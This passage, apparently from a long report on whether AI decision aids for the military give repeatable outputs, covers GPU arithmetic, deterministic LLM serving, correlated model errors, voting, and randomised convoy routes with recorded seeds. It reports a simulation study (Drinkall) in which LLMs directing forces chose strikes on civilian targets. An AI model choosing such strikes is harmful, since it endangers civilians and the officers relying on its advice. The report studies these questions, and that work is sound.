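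Rounding alone doesn't make a system vary, because the same additions in the same order always give the same result. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of processor that runs most LLMs, and got identical bits every time. It points out that the programs that run an LLM normally avoid additions whose order depends on which of the GPU's thousands of cores finishes first. On this evidence, something outside the calculation has to change the order. Many engineers, as well as Yuan and colleagues, instead attribute the variation to the cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions.

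### How one word changes the rest

A small error in a score usually has no effect, because the leading token is far ahead of the others. It can change the output when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show a model answering the same question twice at a temperature of 0. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" had 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent, so the model wrote "have" instead of "know".

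An LLM treats the words it has already written as part of its input, so once two runs differ by a word, they are continuing different texts. *LLM-42* reports an experiment in which the model Llama-3.1-8B answered 350 requests, first one at a time and then on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs diverged almost immediately.

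Long answers give a near-tie more chances to occur. If each token has an independent probability p of changing, an answer of L tokens changes with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, an answer of 100 tokens changes 1 percent of the time, one of 1,000 tokens about 10 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens 63 percent of the time. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used this calculation in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* to predict how often answers would change between types of GPU. Their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates. They also found that about 1 percent of tokens are close calls, in which the most likely token is less than about 11 percent more likely than the runner-up.

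The formula explains why reasoning models, which write long passages of working before they answer, are especially hard to repeat word for word. According to Cooper and colleagues, it also shows that making the arithmetic ten times more precise makes changes in the output about ten times rarer, but only exact agreement eliminates them.

### Server load

A server groups requests from many users into a batch because a GPU processes them faster that way. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, use different methods for different batch sizes. In a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and then adds their partial results.

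Splitting a sum between cores changes the order of the additions, which can change the result. For example, a single core that adds 10²⁰, 0.1, −10²⁰ and 0.1 in turn gets 0.1. If two cores take half each, their partial sums are 10²⁰ and −10²⁰, and the total is 0. The right answer is 0.2. The number of people using a server can change how it splits sums, so an analyst's answer can depend on how many others are using it, even though none of their text reaches her.

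Thinking Machines Lab considers changing batch sizes the main reason that LLM services give different answers at a temperature of 0. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names them as the largest source of variation. To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at a temperature of 0. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

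Both phrases are correct, and much of this variation is harmless in the same way. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school-level maths problems to two models at three levels of server load. With Qwen3-30B, the wording of the solution changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. With Llama-3.1-70B, the wording changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Qwen3-30B therefore failed the strictest standard, identical bits, on 60 percent of the problems, but failed to reach the same decision on only 2.5 percent.

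Unlike a maths problem, a request for a plan has no single right answer on which different lines of reasoning can converge, so a change in a plan's wording is more likely to change the decision. The timing of tests also matters, because a headquarters' server will probably be busiest in a crisis, and a test in a quiet week may not cover the batch sizes that officers will encounter then.

### Batch-invariant computation

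Engineers can remove the effect of load by making every kernel add a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This is called batch-invariant computation. Thinking Machines Lab's method works as follows:

1. Find the operations that add up many numbers. An LLM has three main kinds: normalisation, which rescales the numbers for each token; matrix multiplication; and attention, which relates each token to the ones before it. Most other operations handle each number separately, so the batch can't affect them.
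2. For normalisation, give each token's whole sum to one core, even if this leaves other cores idle when the batch is small.
3. For matrix multiplication, choose one way of dividing the work and use it for every batch size. This costs about 20 percent of the speed of NVIDIA's own library.
4. For attention, fix the length of the pieces instead of their number. These sums grow with the text and become too long for one core. A standard kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, or into some other number when the load changes. The batch-invariant kernel always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

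Attention needs one more precaution. A server may read a long prompt all at once or in parts, and it caches its results for earlier tokens. If the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it can split the same calculation at different points from run to run. The software therefore adds the new tokens to the cache before it calculates attention.

With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the company improved the attention kernel.

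### What deterministic serving costs

Two widely used programs for running LLMs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes based on the same idea. These modes can slow a shared server. According to *LLM-42*, a server with 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second normally but only about 415 in deterministic mode, even though only one request needed a repeatable answer. *CoRun* (2026) puts the loss of throughput at up to 74 percent. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard software, with the largest slowdowns on overloaded servers.

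Several designs from 2026 reduce this slowdown. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that variation arises when the software chooses between them based on the batch. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that determine this choice. In tests on two models, each running on four GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software. It was about as accurate on the maths problems as SGLang's deterministic mode.

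*CoRun* relies on another property of ordinary kernels. Most of them give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of a given shape, so *CoRun* adds padding to keep the shape constant. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch's size and shape and keeps the standard kernels.

*LLM-42* generates text at full speed, rechecks each stretch under fixed conditions, and returns to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of requests need no correction, and users who don't ask for determinism see almost no slowdown. Xin and colleagues report that Detent was faster than *LLM-42* for ordinary chat traffic even when only 2 percent of requests had to be deterministic, but they designed one of the two systems and adapted the other for the test. On long documents, *LLM-42* was slightly faster when no more than a fifth of requests had to be deterministic.

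A mode labelled deterministic may still vary. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define an LLM service as deterministic if, for a fixed model and configuration, the same prompt and the same starting state of the random generator always produce bit-identical scores at every position. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, both modes failed in every category of test. When the researchers fed Gemma a prompt in pieces of different sizes, vLLM's mode produced no matches in 90 comparisons.

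These tests compared raw scores, and many of the mismatches would not have changed the output text. Still, an army can't assume that a deterministic mode that works for one model will work for another. Qin and colleagues built their own engine and used proof-checking software to show that its scheduling, cache and kernels preserve the scores. The engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than SGLang's.

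### Different hardware and software

Batch-invariant kernels guarantee bit-identical results only on the same type of GPU. Each generation of NVIDIA chips does some arithmetic slightly differently, in ways the company doesn't document, and the software picks different kernels for different chips. An investigator may therefore be unable to reproduce an output on newer machines than the ones used at the time of the strike.

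Yuan and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of 0 on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, varied the most. Its accuracy on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or almost three problems. The length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same problems.

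The same researchers repeated the test in FP32, a format with 16 more bits of precision than BF16. On a larger set of maths problems, the share of answers that differed between set-ups fell from over 90 percent to 2.2 percent. FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs, so they designed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It needs 34 percent less memory than FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of its answers differed.

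Cooper and colleagues tested three small models on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Depending on the model and the test, between 31 and 100 percent of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. LayerCast reduced that share to about half a percent or less. Their own method, ReproFuse, avoids the undocumented circuits and fixes the order of the additions in most of the model. It left no differences in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, one problem still produced different text but the same final answer. ReproFuse also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

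The largest model in those speed and text comparisons had eight billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so it is unclear how well the method would scale. Keeping a few of the old GPUs in storage is simpler for an investigator. If that isn't possible, a tool called Hawkeye can imitate their matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, but roughly ten times slower.

Software updates can change a model's outputs, just as new hardware can. A new version of a serving program may use different kernels, and even Detent's outputs can change when an engineer retunes it for a different pattern of traffic. An army that wants bit-identical outputs has to freeze the serving software and its settings along with the model.

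### Model updates

None of these techniques helps if the supplier replaces the model, because the new model has different weights w and may behave differently on average as well as from run to run. The change could be large. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which LLMs directed military forces. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. These models come from different companies, and two versions of one company's model might be closer. But an officer who isn't told about a switch would see the advice change without knowing why.

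Intermediaries create a similar problem. Dhage reached his models through OpenRouter, a service that can send a request to any of several hosting companies. He had to use the same host for every run of a given model, because automatic routing would have mixed variation between hosts with variation between runs.

An army can avoid silent updates by holding its own copy of the weights, if the model is open-weight or the supplier agrees. Otherwise it needs a contract that names a fixed version, and must trust the supplier to honor it. Rerunning a stored set of questions every day would reveal a large change, but ordinary variation from server load could hide a small one.

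### Live data

An input can change without anyone noticing. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into every prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the date differed between runs, and that alone changed the output text for up to 38 percent of problems. Such changes can look like variation between GPUs, so the researchers fixed the date for all the results they report.

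Agents take in far more live data because they search databases, read messages and call other programs while they work. If an agent planning the move to the river crossing checks the vehicles' fuel at 2 a.m. and again at 5 a.m., it will get different numbers and should give a different answer. The system may still be deterministic, because the input x has changed. Removing this variation in live use would mean ignoring new information, which no commander would want.

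Engineers can save everything that an agent's tools return and feed it back in the same order during a rerun. This works only if the agent makes the same requests again. If server load changes one word early in the model's output, the agent may query a different database, and the saved data will contain no matching result. The model's arithmetic therefore has to be repeatable before saved data can make the whole agent repeatable.

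### How much decisions vary

Most of these experiments measured changes in text or in answers to maths problems. There is less evidence about decisions, and only a little of it concerns military ones.

The clearest military evidence comes from an old study, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024), which collected free-text recommendations from five LLMs in a simulated crisis. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. All five ran at their default temperature of 1, so the results include variation from random sampling, which a user could have turned off. Each model's recommendations varied less after a specific incident, and the researchers suspected this was because the incident left fewer reasonable options.

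*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests frontier models on scenarios about escalation and arms control. It cites Shrivastava's study for the effect of running the same prompt again. It also cites work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English, but that is a robustness failure, because the input changed. It is still unclear how often current models reverse a military recommendation on an identical rerun.

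*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, the June 2026 paper on advice for students, reports conflicting flip rates. It tested three systems built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and submitted each of 800 students' cases ten times. One results table gives rates of 2.9, 0.8 and 0.2 percent for the three systems, while another gives 11.0, 2.1 and 6.6 percent.

A different way of counting can't explain the gap between the two tables. If one counted changed trials and the other counted students with at least one change, the second figure could be at most nine times the first, because each student's case was rerun nine times. For the third system it is 33 times as large. The safest reading is that these systems changed their advice between 0.2 and 11 percent of the time. In both tables, the system with the highest figure ran at a temperature of 0.7, while the other two ran at 0.1. The author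 works at the company Verificate and favours a deterministic alternative of their own design.

Dhage's August 2026 study used invented office tasks, so it is not military either. He first measured how often two small open-weight models produced their most common record of steps. He then limited the agents to a fixed sequence of steps, with one permitted tool in each, and checked every output. Finally, he added a fixed format for their plans.

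| Task and model | No constraints | Fixed steps and tools | Fixed plan format added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Loan losses, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract clauses, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Contract clauses, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The first set of constraints made the records less consistent on the contract task. Dhage traced this to the wording of the free-text plans, which those constraints did not cover. Part of the final improvement therefore comes from a change in how the records are kept, because the last version logs a standard list of steps instead of the model's own words. The full set of constraints made Gemma 41 to 47 percent slower than with no constraints, but it made Qwen 14 to 25 percent faster because Qwen seldom had to rewrite its plan.

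Both tasks had the same four steps every time, from loading the data to writing a report. An agent that plans a brigade's river crossing has no such sequence, and imposing one would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

### What each kind of system can achieve

| System | Strongest repeatability within reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Object classifier | Identical bits on fixed hardware and software; almost always the same decision on other hardware | Small |
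| LLM on the army's own server | Identical bits for a fixed model, GPU type, software and settings | 4 to 17 percent more time per token with Detent; 1.67 to 10.3 times as long with built-in modes |
| LLM hosted by a vendor | A stable distribution while the version stays the same; usually the same decision at a temperature of 0 if the question has a clear answer | A contract for a fixed version, or a dedicated server |
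| Agent | The same decision on a fixed procedure with saved data | Less freedom for the agent; between 25 percent faster and 47 percent slower in Dhage's tests |

The entry for classifiers rests more on how they work than on experiments. A classifier doesn't sample, and it produces one short output, so an early difference can't grow as it does in text. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* describes a network with about 624,000 parameters that produces a decision in under five milliseconds on one core of an ordinary processor. An army can run a network that small on one input at a time, without batching. An image classifier is usually larger and may need a GPU, where batch size and chip type can alter the last digits of a score.

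Those digits matter only when a score lies very close to the 0.80 threshold. Rounding scores to two decimals before applying the threshold only moves the sensitive point to 0.795. A designer could instead send every score between 0.79 and 0.81 to the officer as "uncertain". That creates two new boundaries, but crossing either one changes the label by a single step, never directly from "possible launcher" to "no launcher".

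A locally run LLM can be as repeatable as a classifier if the army controls the whole server. For a single user on a laptop, the simplest way to achieve this is to send one request at a time and clear the cache between requests, so that every run starts from the same state. A headquarters with many users would need one of the deterministic serving systems, and should test it with its own model first, given how the built-in modes behaved with Gemma.

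A vendor could offer the same guarantee, since the techniques don't depend on who owns the server. But a customer can't see the batch size, the kernels or the weights, so matching outputs are the only evidence that the vendor has kept its promise. Running the model in a government cloud protects the data, but doesn't by itself keep the load or the software version constant. Drinkall lists Claude as hosted this way for classified work, through Amazon's cloud service and Palantir.

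Agents combine every cause of variation, so an agent is only as repeatable as its least repeatable part. An army can get the same decision on every run from an agent that follows a checklist and chooses from a short list of outputs, such as "refuel" or "do not refuel". It could get bit-for-bit identical output only by fixing the model, the serving software and every tool's reply, which is possible in a rerun but not when the agent is working with live data. For open-ended planning with memory, even a stable distribution of outputs is doubtful, because the memory keeps changing.

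## Whether a repeatable decision is a safer one

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a U.S. Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot missile battery protecting the local air base never fired. Its software had made the same tiny rounding error every tenth of a second for 100 hours. The error's regularity made it easy to find and correct but did not prevent the failure.

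### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery's computer measured time by counting tenths of a second since its last restart. To predict where a Scud would appear next, the software converted that count into seconds, in effect by multiplying it by 0.1. A binary computer cannot store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal. The Patriot's computer had room for only 24 bits, and GAO's figures imply that each tenth of a second came out too short by about 0.0000000954 seconds. After 100 hours, the count had reached 3,600,000:

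3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

Once the radar had detected a missile, the software calculated a range gate, a small region of sky where the missile should be next, and ignored everything outside it. The clock error moved the range gate away from the missile.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
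| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the system could no longer track an incoming missile because the missile would fall outside its range gate. The Patriot battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The attack also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

Two Patriots with the same software and the same running time would have made the same error, so comparing them would not have revealed it. A one-hour test would have shown a shift of only seven metres. The clock count is part of the configuration c in the formula y = f(x, w, c, s), so c kept changing even though nobody touched the settings.

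Because the error was regular, it was easier to diagnose once someone had recorded it. Israeli crews attached data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February the U.S. Army office that maintained the software received their data. The range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Because the shift grew in proportion to time, it would reach 50 percent, the point at which the system lost its target, after 20 hours. Engineers would have needed far more recordings to diagnose a fault that appeared at random in one of every hundred engagements. The Army released a correction on 16 February, and GAO later checked it by redoing the key calculations.

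The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the attack. Restarting the system every few hours would have prevented the error in the meantime, and a restart took only 60 to 90 seconds. But Army officials had not used the Israeli data to work out the 20-hour limit, and their warning to crews on 21 February mentioned "very long run times" but gave no figure. U.S. commanders had also decided against using data recorders because they feared these might shut the system down. Because the error was repeatable, the Army had a good chance to prevent the deaths, but only if people recorded the error, did a simple calculation and told the crews in time.

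### Nearly identical inputs

Repeatability guarantees the same output only for the same input, and conditions in war can differ from those a system was designed for. Engineers designed the Patriot air defense system to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe, flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move after a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War, it stayed in place for days and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. Conditions also change from one moment to the next. A drone's camera almost never takes two identical images of a vehicle, because the drone moves, branches sway and the sensor adds random noise. Repeatability therefore gives an officer very little assurance about the system's output for the next image.

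Suppose an army lowers the threshold for alerts from 0.80 to 0.50 because it would rather check more false alarms than miss a launcher. The drone takes two nearly identical images of a vehicle, and the classifier gives them scores of 0.499 and 0.501. The software raises an alert only for the second. Rerunning either image would give the same score, so the system has a flip rate of zero, yet it makes opposite decisions about the same vehicle.

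A deterministic classifier could often make opposite decisions about the same vehicle from different images. If the vehicle's scores are normally distributed across images, with a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.02, about 16 percent will fall below a threshold of 0.50. Two images will lead to opposite decisions about 27 percent of the time. An officer watching the screen could not tell this classifier from one whose output varied at random.

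Engineers can reduce the problem by averaging scores from several images. If the noise in each image is independent, averaging ten scores cuts the chance of a result below 0.50 to less than 0.1 percent. The benefit will be smaller in practice, since consecutive images share the same light and almost the same angle. Averaging also can't correct a classifier that consistently gives a fuel tanker a high score.

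Robustness therefore needs its own tests, in which testers change the input slightly and see whether the decision changes. Determinism makes these tests easier to interpret. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the answer choices on 1,037 questions from the U.S. law school admission test. Answers went from right to wrong, or the reverse, on 0.5 to 6.2 percent of questions for six large models and on 25 to 30 percent for two small ones. Gains and losses nearly balanced in the small models, which Ku takes as a sign that their answers varied at random and did not depend on the order. If the models had given the same answer on every rerun, only the new order could have caused a change.

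### Copies that fail together

Engineers often add a backup to protect a critical system, but the backup may not help if it runs the same software. The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, with two units for measuring its position and movement that had identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds after lift-off the backup unit shut down, and the active unit followed within 72 milliseconds. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

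The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced both shutdowns to software reused from Ariane 4. Its engineers had left one number unprotected because they thought it would always fit in the 16 bits reserved for it. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, and the number grew too large in both units. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. The board criticised a design culture that prepared only for random hardware faults, because a backup can handle those but not a design error that both units share.

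As with the Patriot, repeatability helped investigators after the failure. They reproduced it in a simulation and confirmed it from the memory of the recovered units. They also found that a ground test with a simulated Ariane 5 flight path would have exposed the error before launch.

A second sensor can cut a classifier's error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only if the two fail independently. An exact copy of the classifier that receives the same image repeats every mistake, so the error rate remains one in a thousand. A vote among three exact copies has the same weakness, since all three give the same answer. Copies do protect against a broken processor, but not against errors in the software or the weights.

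An army that installs one classifier on 100 drones faces a milder version of this problem. Suppose each drone has a 2 percent chance of mistaking a certain kind of tanker for a launcher. If the drones err independently, about two will make the mistake. If they always err together, there is a 2 percent chance that all 100 will make it, and otherwise none will. The average is two mistakes either way, but 100 wrongful alerts on one day could do much more damage than two a day for 50 days. Real drones see their targets from different angles, so they would fall somewhere between these extremes. An advantage of the shared classifier is that a single correction fixes every drone.

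Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so buying several helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 forecasting questions. These were older models, and some of the answers may have leaked into their training data. But forecasting is close to what a military staff does when it estimates an enemy's next move, so three models that agree about the enemy should not count as three independent opinions.

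Shared errors also limit how accurate a vote can be. If all the models fail on the same fraction β of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more often than 1 − β. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 maths problems, and all of them got the same 17 wrong. That makes β 5.2 percent and the ceiling 94.8 percent. Seventeen failures are too few for a precise figure, and Chen gives a range for β of 3.0 to 8.1 percent. Estimating β from how often pairs of models failed together gave only about 2.1 percent. A tester who compares models two at a time may therefore underestimate how often the whole group fails.

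### Voting over several answers

A vote among several answers from one model can still improve accuracy if the answers differ. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one with probability p on each independent run. The chance that a vote of five runs is right is the chance that at least three of them are:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The vote is right 84 percent of the time if p is 0.7, but only 32 percent if p is 0.4. Voting makes the model's most common answer win more often, whether or not that answer is correct.

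Voting also makes the system more repeatable. When p is 0.7, two single runs disagree 42 percent of the time, while two five-run votes disagree 27 percent of the time. Voting could therefore suit both people who want repeatable answers and people who want a low error rate, as long as the model is usually right.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote over a model's repeated answers can pick the right one even if the model is right less than half the time, provided its wrong answers are scattered. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early example in which a vote over 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on school maths from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

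Newer models make fewer mistakes for voting to correct. In Ku's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 97.3 percent of the 1,037 law school questions correctly on its first run, and a vote of five runs raised this to 99.0 percent. The vote cut mistakes from 28 to 10 and introduced no new ones. However, GPT-5 scored 98.8 percent in a separate single run on the same questions, so its first run in the voting test may have been a poor one. On most of the questions it still got wrong after the vote, GPT-5 had given the same wrong answer in all five runs.

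*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Althoubi compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. Reasoning made the models more accurate but also made their remaining mistakes more alike in all ten comparisons. On one set of maths problems, two wrong answers from the larger model matched 49 percent of the time with reasoning and 30 percent without. Across the eight models he tested, a vote of eight answers on these problems recovered about a quarter of the missing accuracy. He also tried giving more weight to answers the model seemed more confident in, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and test did significantly better than a plain vote.

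Voting, which means running a model many times and taking its most common answer, can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, collected 64 answers from each of two small models to 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised the models' average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent. But it made a correct answer less likely on 56.6 percent of questions for one model and 65.7 percent for the other, because the most common answer to those questions was usually wrong. Even on the questions where their answers agreed most, the models were right only 52.5 and 28.6 percent of the time. An officer who gets the same recommendation from an LLM in nearly every run should therefore not conclude that it is probably right.

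These studies mostly compare voting with a single random answer, but an army that requires determinism would probably use a single answer at a temperature of 0. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and Wojtczak, 2026) compares voting with that kind of answer, using small models that can run on a local device. Voting among five answers replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 3 to 10.5 percent of prompts. For one model on one maths test, these losses outnumbered the gains, and accuracy fell by 3 points. The models were right only 15 to 36 percent of the time even with voting, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

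A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Giving weak and strong models equal votes probably lowered the score too.

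Running code may be a better check on a model's answer than collecting more answers of the same kind. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took majority votes over 16 answers by three open-weight models on 150 competition maths questions. The votes were right 78.4 percent of the time. When a vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 only 43 percent of the time, so choosing better among them could not have fixed most of the mistakes. Ma and Zhang then had each model write eight programs to solve each question and ran them. Replacing the vote whenever at least six programs agreed on a different answer corrected 2.6 mistakes per 100 questions and introduced none. Eight more written answers from the same model changed almost nothing. A military staff could check fuel or march times the same way, but not questions that nobody can express as a calculation.

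All these experiments used questions with an answer key, and most had short answers that a computer could count. Five plans for crossing a river may all differ, so someone would have to decide which of them count as the same before there could be a majority. It is unclear whether voting improves military plans.

Voting across several runs helps only if the answers can differ, which is possible in a deterministic system. At a temperature of 0, a deterministic server gives the same answer on all five runs, so the vote is useless. If an engineer instead sets the temperature above 0 and uses a different recorded seed for each run, the answers can differ and an investigator can still replay the vote.

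### An enemy who learns the pattern

Repeatability can be dangerous when an opponent watches and adapts. Suppose a convoy must take either a northern or a southern road every night, and the enemy has enough fighters to ambush only one. Once the enemy learns that the convoy always takes the northern road, it can ambush the convoy every time. Tossing a coin each night to choose the road would reduce the enemy's chance of picking the right one to half.

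Suppose more generally that the convoy goes north with probability q and the enemy knows q. The enemy will wait on the likelier road, so the chance of an ambush is the larger of q and 1 − q, which is lowest when q is one half. An LLM whose answers vary is therefore a poor substitute for a coin toss, because it may favor one option. In the earlier example of a planning aid choosing a ford, the model wrote "northern" 73 percent of the time, and an enemy who knew that would succeed 73 percent of the time.

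A coin is no longer the best choice if one road is more dangerous. If an ambush destroys six vehicles on the narrow northern road but only three on the southern one, the results are as follows:

| Convoy's choice | Expected loss if the enemy waits in the north | Expected loss if the enemy waits in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Always south | 0 | 3 |
| North half the time | 3 | 1.5 |
| North one third of the time | 2 | 2 |

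An enemy who knows the convoy's habits will wait on the road where it expects to destroy more vehicles. If the convoy chooses its road by tossing a coin, it then loses three vehicles per trip on average, the same as if it always went south. If it goes north with probability one third, it loses two on average, wherever the enemy waits. Good randomisation therefore depends on calculating the right probabilities, and that calculation can be fully deterministic.

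U.S. agencies have used this approach for almost two decades. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes ARMOR, a program that began randomising police patrols at Los Angeles airport in 2007, and IRIS, which did the same for armed marshals on flights from 2009. The Coast Guard has used a third program, PROTECT, in the port of Boston since April 2011. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) explains that the program assigns values to possible targets and calculates how often boats should visit each. It assumes that attackers have watched long enough to learn these probabilities. *Who Let the Guards Out* (2024), which presents a visual tool for planning such patrols, also assumes the worst case, in which an intruder already knows everything about the patrol policy.

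Evidence that these programs improve security is limited because terrorist attacks are too rare to show whether the programs reduce them. Perrault and colleagues report that patrols became less predictable with PROTECT and that airport police seized more guns and drugs after adopting ARMOR, but other changes could have contributed. The best evidence comes from the Los Angeles subway, where randomised patrols caught significantly more fare evaders than the usual patrols in a 21-day comparison in 2013.

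These programs randomise a choice between acceptable options. That does not justify randomising a factual judgment, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher. A random element in the classifier might make it slightly harder for an enemy to design a reliable decoy, but it would also put the driver of a fuel tanker at risk of a strike if the classifier randomly misidentified the tanker as a launcher. An army can reasonably randomise its convoy routes while still requiring repeatable identifications.

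### A secret, recorded seed

An army can make a choice unpredictable to the enemy and still be able to replay it. For the two roads, the software would work like this:

1. It calculates the best probabilities from the estimated losses, in this case one third for the northern road and two thirds for the southern one.
2. It takes a secret seed and uses it to generate a number between 0 and 1.
3. It chooses the northern road if the number is below one third, and the southern road otherwise.
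4. It stores the seed with the inputs and the software version.

An investigator who later enters the same seed and inputs gets the same number and the same road. The enemy may know the program and even the probabilities, but can't tell which road the convoy will take without the seed. The program can therefore be deterministic and still unpredictable to the enemy, because predicting its output requires all the inputs, including the seed.

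The seed has to be hard to guess. If the software takes its seed from the time of day in seconds, there are only 86,400 possibilities, and an enemy with a copy of the program could list the routes each would produce. Under a fifty-fifty rule, every convoy the enemy observes rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so about 17 convoys could be enough to find the right one and predict every later route. The army would need long seeds from a physical source of randomness and a cryptographic generator, so that past choices do not reveal future ones.

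Stored seeds can also be stolen. An enemy who gets a seed before it is used can predict the convoy's route as well as if the convoy always went north. The army can reduce this risk by creating each seed just before it is needed and keeping the record away from vehicles the enemy might capture.

A recorded seed doesn't prove that the choice was honest. A planner who prefers the southern road could try one seed after another until the software picks it, and then record only the last one. A replay would still match the recorded decision. To prevent this, someone other than the planner has to supply the seed, and the software has to log every attempt.

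The seed also reproduces only the software's choice. In Los Angeles, late trains and medical emergencies kept the first subway patrols from following their schedules, so the designers built a new version that allowed for interruptions. A replay of the original schedule would have shown where the officers were supposed to be, but not where they were. For an LLM, a recorded seed helps only if the server's arithmetic is repeatable too.

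## Checking decisions against ground truth

A replay can confirm that the software marked a vehicle as a possible launcher, but checking whether the vehicle was one requires evidence from outside the software. How soon that evidence becomes available, if ever, depends on what the system produces.

### What an output can be scored against

Object classifiers are the easiest systems to check against ground truth. Testers collect images of known vehicles, label each image, and count how often the classifier's answer matches the label. The labels need an independent source, because if analysts labelled the images just by looking at them, a tanker that resembles a launcher from above may fool both the analyst and the classifier, and testers will count the shared mistake as a success. Labels are more trustworthy when engineers parked the vehicles on a test range themselves, although such vehicles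 are usually easier to see than ones an enemy has hidden.

An investigation after the strike usually establishes the ground truth for a nominated target. The U.S. military calls this a battle damage assessment, and Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* describes its three phases. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the mission.

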